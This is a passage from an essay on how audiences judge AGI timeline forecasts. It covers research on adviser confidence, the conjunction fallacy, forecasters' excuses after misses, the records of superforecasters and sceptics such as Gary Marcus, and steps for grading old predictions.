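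Advisers have good reason to sound sure if clients reward confidence and seldom check it. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which people tried to sell their advice. The sellers were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, including when some were better advisers than others. Van Zant notes that many researchers think overconfident advice is common partly because clients don't hold advisers accountable for it.

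### When confidence backfires

Other experiments show that people lose trust in a confident speaker when they see that the confidence was misplaced. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues gave 48 students one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half. Students believed the confident witness more than the uncertain one when there was no error, but believed the uncertain witness more when there was.

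In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They first favoured the confident witness, but switched after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, concluded that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence to check it against, and then judge whether the speaker was justified in being so sure.

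Judging whether a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy takes some effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* describes four experiments in which five- and six-year-olds paid attention to how confident and how accurate a speaker was, but only adults noticed whether the two matched. Adults did this less well when they had to do a second task at the same time. Someone who hears an AGI forecast on a podcast while driving may have similar difficulty.

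### Do people want certainty?

Scientists sometimes worry that audiences will ignore them if they admit what they don't know. When asked what a responsible scientific adviser should do about this, Moore replied, "I'm not sure that I have a great answer," in a news report reposted in *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* (Elfenbein, 2009).

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people accept some kinds of uncertainty from an adviser. In the eleven studies of *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, such as that day's baseball games. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives some of the wordings. Participants thought less of an adviser who began with "I am not sure, but". They did not mind one who said that the Chicago Cubs had a 57% chance of winning, or who gave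 a range of likely scores. Given a choice, most preferred an adviser who expressed uncertainty in this way to one who simply said the Cubs would win. However, they disliked the word "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, asked 17,615 people in twelve studies to predict things such as the total points in a football game. Participants then saw a forecast, such as 45 points, and some also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In eleven of the studies, people followed the forecast more when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The effect did not depend on whether the advice was good.

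These results are compatible with the preference for the overconfident stock adviser. Price and Stone's advisers both gave probabilities, and the students preferred the more extreme ones. Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities and ranges with an unqualified prediction. People seem to accept that the future is uncertain but want an adviser who knows how uncertain it is. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 may therefore lose little influence, while one who says "I really don't know, but maybe 2035" may lose some.

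Audiences also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used a short test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested that certainty was possible. High scorers should therefore be suspicious of anyone who is sure of an AGI date. But a company leader can suggest that the situation is more certain than it looks by mentioning unreleased models, and reflective listeners might then trust the leader as much as others do.

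### Advisers who bring bad news

Many AGI forecasts are unwelcome because they come with warnings about lost jobs or human extinction. If audiences distrust people who bring bad news, confidence might not help these forecasters.

Stavrova and Evans (2019), in *Examining the trade-off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, asked 144 Americans to imagine owning a small clothing business and hiring two analysts. One analyst was 80% certain of his sales forecast and the other 76%. Participants preferred the more certain analyst when he also predicted the larger rise in sales (5% rather than 1%), but had no clear preference when he predicted the smaller rise.

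A later experiment, in which 230 people played the business owner, did not replicate this. One analyst was 80% certain and the other 60%. Participants preferred the more certain analyst by the same margin whether he was the more optimistic or the more pessimistic of the two. The wider gap in certainty may explain the different result, as a gap of four percentage points is easy to ignore. Participants still found the more certain analyst less warm when he was pessimistic. Another 232 people, who played the analyst, expected clients to punish pessimism more than the clients actually did.

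People who give confident warnings about AGI can probably persuade audiences even if those audiences like them less. But it is unclear which forecasts count as bad news, because an early date may thrill an investor and frighten a translator.

### AGI dates and missing feedback

People who hear a prediction of AGI by 2035 are in much the same position as the participants who received no feedback, because nobody can check it for nine years. For older forecasts, the position is closer to costly feedback. A listener could look up what the speaker predicted in 2023, work out what the terms meant and decide whether it came true, but that can take an afternoon. If the weight-guessing results apply to AGI forecasts, confidence should increase a forecaster's influence, and listeners should be least inclined to check the most confident speakers.

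This is an inference from experiments on other subjects. Participants judged body weights, shares, ball games and witnesses, usually for small prizes, and typically heard one or two advisers. People who follow AI hear many experts contradict one another, which may make them more suspicious of confidence. They also see how some near-term forecasts turn out, such as those about how much code AI would write by a certain month.

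Participants without feedback weren't necessarily irrational. They knew their adviser had seen a better photograph, and they had no reason to think his confidence was fake. Listeners who give weight to the head of an AI company because he has seen unreleased models are reasoning the same way. In both cases, listeners can't tell how much of the speaker's confidence comes from having better information.

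### Experiments with AI timelines

A few researchers have tested how people react to claims about AI. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes the most relevant experiment, in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults either no text or one of three short texts. Each text reported that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the text. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

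Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried. Together, the three texts, which gave dates of 2026, 2030 and 2060, slightly raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for measures such as retraining or a universal basic income. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 text significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 may have seemed more credible than the earlier dates, but they did not test this.

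The result gives some reason to doubt that audiences will believe any bold date. But Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, before most of the progress that makes early dates plausible now. They also varied how soon AI would arrive but not how sure the experts were, so the experiment doesn't test the confidence heuristic.

People at a live event were easier to persuade. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then spent another 48 answering questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. Among 89 audience members surveyed before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70% (Kestin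 and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. After about an hour, newcomers had also gained the most confidence in their own answers.

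The study had no control group, and people who attend such a talk are hardly typical. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two people who reported the results. The study was about the danger of AI rather than when AGI will arrive, and it can't separate the effect of Soares's confidence from that of his arguments. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if listeners who know little about a subject rely more on the speaker. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that short readings about AI risk did not significantly change the beliefs of participants with training or work experience in machine learning, which fits the same pattern.

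The wider public doesn't seem to have adopted the dates AI companies announce. Many respondents to a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), thought human-level AI was more than twenty years away. Confident early dates may have persuaded investors, officials and people who follow AI closely, but not most other people. The outcomes of another experiment on beliefs about technological progress, *Anticipating AI*, were hidden in its registry entry until its planned end date of September 30, 2026.

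### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Forecasters often present a date as the end of a story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, then everything else. Each added detail can make the story more convincing, even though it also makes the story less likely to be true.

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. Psychologists call this error the conjunction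 effect. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, so the combination was easier to imagine.

Suppose someone says that AI will automate AI research by 2028, that this will greatly speed up progress, and that AGI will follow by 2030. Say the first step has a 60% chance, the second has a 50% chance if the first happens, and the third has a 60% chance if both happen. The whole story then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18%. If there is another 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 in some other way, the total chance of AGI by 2030 is 28%. Listeners who find the story vivid may give the story alone a 40% chance, which is higher than the chance of AGI by any route.

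Sceptics can benefit from the effect too. "AI companies will run out of training data, investors will panic and progress will stall until 2045" sounds more likely than "there will be no AGI before 2045", but it must be less likely.

Some of the extra belief can be justified. A listener who had never thought of automated AI research as a route to AGI has good reason to raise their estimate of AGI by 2030 after hearing about it. The mistake is to rate AGI by 2030 through automated research as more likely than AGI by 2030 by any route.

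The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case they aren't breaking any rule of probability. He also argued that the error shrinks when people think in counts. Tversky and Kahneman had already seen this with a question about a health survey. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did when the question asked for the number of men out of 100. An interviewer could therefore ask a forecaster to imagine 100 possible futures, and to say how many contain AGI by 2030 and how many reach it in the way the story describes.

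### One spectacular hit

Audiences are also impressed by forecasters who once predicted something few others expected. "Predicting the Next Big Thing" (2010), by the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, argues that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. Denrell and Fang derived this from a mathematical model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's regular survey of economists. Economists who had correctly predicted more extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

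Audiences believe confident forecasters because people who overreact to weak evidence make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one happens. Imagine 100 commentators on AI and a 5% chance each year of a leap in progress that surprises most of them. Ten of the commentators predict a leap every year. The other ninety are careful, and one in ten of them predicts a leap when one is coming. When a leap comes, nineteen people will have predicted it, ten reckless and nine careful. The reckless commentators are a tenth of the field but more than half of those who were right, even though they are wrong in nineteen years out of twenty on average.

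The same arithmetic applies to someone who predicts every year that the AI boom will collapse and is eventually right. In both cases, the correct prediction looks impressive because the audience doesn't see the other nineteen.

This is no reason to count a correct bold forecast against the person who made it. Nine of the nineteen in the example had seen real evidence. Denrell and Fang's argument is also weaker when a forecaster has better information than everyone else or rarely makes bold predictions. Julian Schrittwieser's forecast that models would work for a full day by mid-2026 was bold, but he derived it from a published trend, so readers could judge his reasoning before they knew the result.

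### Why a missed date costs little

The witness experiments suggest that a confident forecaster who misses a date should lose more credibility than a hesitant one. This may not happen in practice, because forecasters can usually argue about whether they were wrong, whereas the students who read the transcript could see plainly that the witness was.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected thousands of predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and he went back to some of the experts once the outcomes were known. Those whose predictions had failed were more likely than the others to endorse arguments for why a failure didn't count. They also changed their minds less than they should have, given what they had earlier said the outcome would show. The table lists the seven kinds of excuses Tetlock identified, with invented examples about AGI.

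| Excuse | How an AGI forecaster might put it |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the prediction weren't met | "I was assuming that funding would keep growing." |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the war that cut off the chips." |
| It almost happened | "The model passed every test but one." |
| Only the timing was off | "It will be here next year." |
| The subject is unpredictable | "AI is too chaotic for anyone to get the year right." |
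| It was the right mistake to make | "It's better to warn people too early than too late." |
| An unlikely outcome happened | "I said 70%, so there was always a 30% chance of this." |

Any of these can be true, but a condition is an excuse if the forecaster first mentions it after the deadline. Lifland and colleagues' condition is fair because they stated it beforehand, when they forecast automated AI researchers in 2027 "barring" a deliberate slowdown.

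The excuse that a forecast was only off on timing is weaker for AGI than for most of the topics Tetlock studied. An expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within two years was right about the main event and slightly wrong about the date. When somebody predicts that AGI will arrive in 2025, the year is often the only part others dispute, so getting the year wrong means getting the main point wrong, though a small error is still better than a large one.

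Cautious forecasters can use the same excuses. A professor who said in 2020 that AI would not prove a famous conjecture before 2050 could now say that mathematics was a special case, or that it is better to underestimate a technology than to hype it.

Forecasters can also avoid admitting a miss by changing what counts as AGI, which works best when they never defined it. When Elon Musk last moved the date of his prediction, he limited the claim to digital work. Sceptics also change definitions, but they make them stricter. After Deep Blue won, hardly anyone still treated championship chess as a sign of general intelligence. That was reasonable, but it meant that people who had predicted the win got little credit.

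Critics of AGI forecasts sometimes compare believers to a doomsday group. The comparison comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described the followers of Dorothy Martin, who lived in a Chicago suburb. Martin predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger and his colleagues joined the group with several hired observers. They reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the most committed members believed more strongly and began seeking converts, though they had previously avoided publicity. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Members who had given up jobs and possessions could reduce the discomfort by persuading others that they had been right.

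The story is probably wrong. In "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'" (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive and found that the group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due. After the date passed, Martin recanted, the group soon broke up and the recruiting stopped. The observers had also interfered heavily. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the book's climactic events. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his coauthors knew this.

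Kelly's findings concern one small group, and people can still cling to failed predictions. Tetlock's experts did, and they weren't members of a UFO group infiltrated by researchers. But *When Prophecy Fails* can't support the claim that a missed AGI date will make believers more fervent. David Shapiro's move from a missed AGI date to a prediction of superintelligence isn't clear evidence for that claim either, because AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, which also gave him better reason to expect rapid progress.

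## Have cautious forecasters been more accurate?

Forecasters who said that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025 were right, but so was anyone who simply says "not yet" every year, and that person will be right until AGI arrives. The failure of confident AGI dates is therefore not enough reason to always believe the later of two dates, though people who have watched those dates fail may do so. To find out whether cautious forecasters understand AI better, we need questions that could have gone either way, such as how well AI would score on a particular test by a particular date.

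### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to change one another's minds. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in one of the subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

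| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these four results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If we treat the figures as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But better language models raised performance on all four tests, so anyone who underestimated the models was likely to miss several questions at once.

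Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Short-run accuracy wasn't clearly related to people's views on the risks humanity faces by 2100, so the best scorers' results so far give little reason to trust them more on long-range questions. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher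 Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave it 9%.

An earlier contest had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other tests. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

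Experts' forecasts were too low again in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that other models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looked, but GPT-5.2 still reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

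Superforecasters have since become less cautious. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' median date for AGI is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

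### What researchers expected AI to do

In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the median dates in June 2023 and found that the researchers had been too pessimistic about six milestones and too optimistic about six others. Their date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right.

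When Grace's team repeated the survey in summer 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine of the milestones had arrived by the time Alexander checked, all sooner than the new median dates. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had arrived before the survey began. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey ended, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

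The grading involves some judgement. Alexander's tables are inconsistent about whether AI had learned to transcribe accented speech as well as a person and to build a 3D model from a video. That doesn't affect the contrast between the two surveys much, because he left both tasks out of the nine.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a waiting time that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who thinks "hard, but not impossible" may say six years whenever anyone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates would have moved six years later if everyone did this, and not at all if everyone had kept to their original dates. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. So the 2016 researchers may have been partly lucky that their usual waiting times fit what came next.

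Events since 2023 have revealed large forecasting errors in both directions. Researchers' median date for AI proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066 in the 2016 forecasts and 2037 in the 2022 forecasts. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came forty years before the first date and more than ten before the second, although a mathematician guided much of the work. But the 2016 researchers also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts robots' success rate at 12% on real household tasks, compared with 89.4% on one test in simulation, where conditions are more predictable.

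### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. They were not a cautious group, since half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
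|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
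| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench. Their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high.

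Participants' worst forecasts were about revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it. They greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

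Forecasts of danger were also only partly accurate. The median participant correctly thought OpenAI would probably raise its risk ratings for hacking and for models acting on their own. But they gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it.

RE-Bench also lets us check a more recent milestone forecast. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) by 2028. RE-Bench's tasks include fine-tuning, and AI's average score passed the human baseline in 2025, so AI probably reached the milestone two or three years early.

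In the survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the five technical tests than the rest, with a mean of 0.059 against −0.014. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39), and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Someone's AGI date was therefore almost no help in judging how well they would predict the next year.

Some of the best-known advocates of early dates did well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks three of its staff 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, though it names only those who agreed to share their results. Where they did worst, they had expected too much progress. The group's scenario *AI 2027* also expected too much, predicting a SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025. According to the group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the best score rose from 72% to 74.5%.

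### Gary Marcus and other sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, has made more of his scepticism checkable than most. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, making Nobel-level discoveries with little human help, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

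In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus said that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor marked this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but couldn't pass four tasks. Marcus was also right that AGI wouldn't arrive that year, though Musk had said it probably would. Marcus expected AI agents to remain "far from reliable", and Stanford HAI found that they still failed about one in three attempts on structured tests.

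The bet is still open. Early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI could now translate proofs, but the rules require 20 successes on 20 papers. Writing a Pulitzer-level book with little human help may be harder for AI, and judges will certainly find it harder to agree on whether it has succeeded.

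Some of Marcus's correct predictions were easy to get right. He wrote that hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact, would "continue to haunt" generative AI. He gave no rate, so a single embarrassing example might have been enough to confirm the prediction. He also said that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025, which few people outside the AI industry would have disputed.

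He has also made mistakes, several of which he admits. He doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, let alone one that valued it at more than $150 billion, and later said he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He called his prediction that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment "overstated". For 2025, he suggested with medium confidence that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall, but on March 31 OpenAI announced a funding round that valued it at $300 billion.

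His best-known claim, that AI was "hitting a wall", dates from 2022 and is harder to grade. If he meant that AI would stop improving, he was wrong. METR's time horizons went from about four minutes for GPT-4 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. But he also predicted, more narrowly, that the gains from simply making language models larger would run out. Developers have since relied heavily on other methods, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. That fits the narrower prediction, although it doesn't prove that the gains from larger models had run out.

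Marcus made a stronger claim about agents. He told Newport that the technology behind language models would never deliver the digital workers that companies had promised (*Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*). Agents often performed badly at the time, and one spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu. His forecast now looks wrong for programming, where agents do much of the work at Anthropic. The question remains open for office work in general, since none of the models Epoch AI tried in 2026 met its standard for an employee.

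Marcus has recently returned to writing about AI's finances. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) points out that he warned in 2023 of price wars and scarce profits, and says that profits remain elusive. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the AI bubble seemed to have popped, citing a fall of about 61% in the share price of Oracle, which supplies computing power to OpenAI. Anthropic nevertheless sold shares to the public that month. Even if Marcus is right about the bubble, that would not show that the technology doesn't work, since investors also lost money on the railways.

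The AI pioneer Yann LeCun said in a talk that human-like intelligence will need a new approach because language models only fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). The Riemann proof makes it harder to say that the intelligence is an illusion, but LeCun could accept the proof and still argue that language models will never learn to deal with the physical world. Nobody can settle whether language models are a route to AGI until somebody builds it, and a new approach could arrive early or late.

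The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a greater risk of being proved wrong when he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on January 1, 2018. He promised to review them every year until 2050, and had done so seven times by 2025 (Brooks, 2025). Readers can therefore check his misses without finding his old articles.

By the end of 2025, "imminent AGI" had gone out of vogue, according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), which quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying that "timelines keep expanding". Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, said his timeline had become a bit longer. Within a year, Lifland and colleagues had sharply shortened theirs. People who moved their dates later because progress seemed slow in 2025 did so shortly before it sped up.

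### The case against AGI by 2030

Sceptics who wrote at length in 2025 and 2026 mostly relied on a few arguments. They pointed first to visual puzzles that ordinary people could solve and the best models couldn't. In spring 2025, leading models scored below 5% on one set of these puzzles. The sceptics argued that a model with general intelligence shouldn't need special training to solve a simple new puzzle.

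Their critics replied that people design new tests around the things current models can't do, so a low score at the start is almost guaranteed. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year. This reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. If designers can always find another easy puzzle that the latest model can't solve, the model still lacks something that people have. If designers were finding such puzzles harder to invent, that would be a better sign of progress than any one score.

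Some sceptics also said that most experts and superforecasters put AGI closer to fifty or a hundred years away than to five or ten. That was true of the researchers' answers about automating every occupation, but not of their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which was 2047. The experts who gave these dates had also often underestimated progress on questions that people could check.

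The most interesting dispute was about extrapolation. The combined revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. At that pace, it would pass the world's current annual output, about $111 trillion, in early 2031. Sceptics called this absurd and said that nobody should project a trend without explaining what causes it. For example, buying the shares that have risen most over three years is not a reliable way to get rich.

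Defenders of early dates answered that they didn't need the trend to last that long. If AI companies earned several trillion dollars a year, their models would have to be doing a large part of the world's office work, which would be evidence of something close to AGI. Sceptics replied that this assumes the growth in dispute. Narrow tools can also earn a lot of money, and a company's revenue can stop growing long before its products can do everything.

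The sceptics are right that a trend needs a cause, but their comparison with share prices is misleading. When investors expect a share to rise, they buy it, which raises the price at once and removes the opportunity. But when people notice that AI is improving, they may invest more in it, which helps the trend continue. In the 2022 tournament, the formula that simply extended trends did at least as well as individual experts and superforecasters. This is some support for extrapolating over two or three years, but not for extending the growth in companies' revenue until it exceeds world output.

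### Why neither kind of error gives a date

Forecasters who underestimated test scores misjudged how fast AI was improving, but they may have been right about how much more improvement AGI would require. Suppose someone expected time horizons to double every seven months and they actually double every 3.6 months. If AGI requires ten more doublings, correcting the mistake moves it from nearly six years away to three. If it requires thirty, it moves from seventeen and a half years away to nine. AGI comes sooner than the forecaster thought in both cases, but it could still come in 2029 or 2035, depending on how many doublings it requires.

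Tests may also leave out some of what AGI needs, as METR warns about its own. Epoch AI notes that this issue accounts for much of the disagreement between Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Erdil can accept that scores will rise quickly and still forecast a long timeline, because he considers them weaker evidence about AGI than Lifland does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly observed that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but their usefulness grows at the slower pace predicted by people with long timelines. AI revenue in 2025 is a counterexample, since it grew faster than even a group with short timelines expected.

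A run of failed AGI dates is no better as a guide. Suppose you thought in 2000 that AGI was equally likely to arrive in any year from 2001 to 2100. You would have given it a 5% chance of arriving between 2026 and 2030. By the end of 2025, everyone who had predicted AGI before 2026 was wrong, but your estimate for those five years should have risen to 6.7%, because only 75 of the 100 years were left.

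Under other assumptions, the failures count against early dates. Suppose you think AGI's chance of arriving each year is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Your estimate for next year should then be 5.5%. After ten years without AGI, the 1% figure is more plausible, and your estimate for the following year should drop to 3.5%. The estimate drops because AGI hasn't arrived, so a thousand failed predictions for 2025 lower it no more than one does, though they are evidence about the people who made them.

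Alexander warned in 2023 that people use the poor record of forecasts to "cheat" by treating the uncertainty as if it ran in only one direction. People who want a late date say that forecasters fall for hype, and people who want an early one say that new technology always surprises forecasters. He advised planning as if AI that can do anything humans can will arrive in 10 to 40 years, with a wide margin for error on both sides. According to Taylor, by 2025 Alexander thought AI would be able to replace more than half of humans within five years.

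## How can a timeline claim be checked against a track record?

Readers can't score a forecast of AGI by 2035 until AGI arrives or 2035 ends, but they can look up what the same forecaster predicted for 2024. This takes some care, because admirers and critics can both find examples that suit them, and the forecaster's meaning is often disputable.

### From an old quotation to a grade

Checking a claim starts with the forecaster's original words. Intel's press release credited Justin Rattner with a date that he never gave in his speech, so anyone who graded him on the headline would be judging him on the publicists' claim. Archived pages help when the original has changed or disappeared. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links news stories to numbered claims by named forecasters and keeps a copy of each story. Readers still have to check that a story is relevant to the claim. In October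 the site linked a study of coding agents to Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code. The study found that agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people couldn't review it fast enough. That finding helps show how useful the code was, but not what share of code AI wrote.

The next step is to set a resolution criterion, a rule for what would count as success, preferably before anyone knows the outcome. If the forecaster didn't give one, the fairest substitute is what a careful listener would have understood the forecast to mean at the time. In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt wrote a criterion for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, and under it he gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had been more precise and had also predicted what would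 happen along the way.

The next step is to collect all of the forecaster's dated predictions within limits set beforehand, such as every interview from 2020 to 2025, because the famous predictions aren't a fair sample. Taylor noted in her yearly review that even a broader collection can over-represent people who expect a lot from AI.

The predictions should go to judges who have no stake in the result and who work separately, without knowing who made each one. Ray Kurzweil's reviews of his own predictions gave him about twice the success rate that outside volunteers did. Reporting how often the judges disagreed also helps. If they split on a fifth of the predictions, a gap of three percentage points between two forecasters' success rates means very little.

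### Two scoring rules

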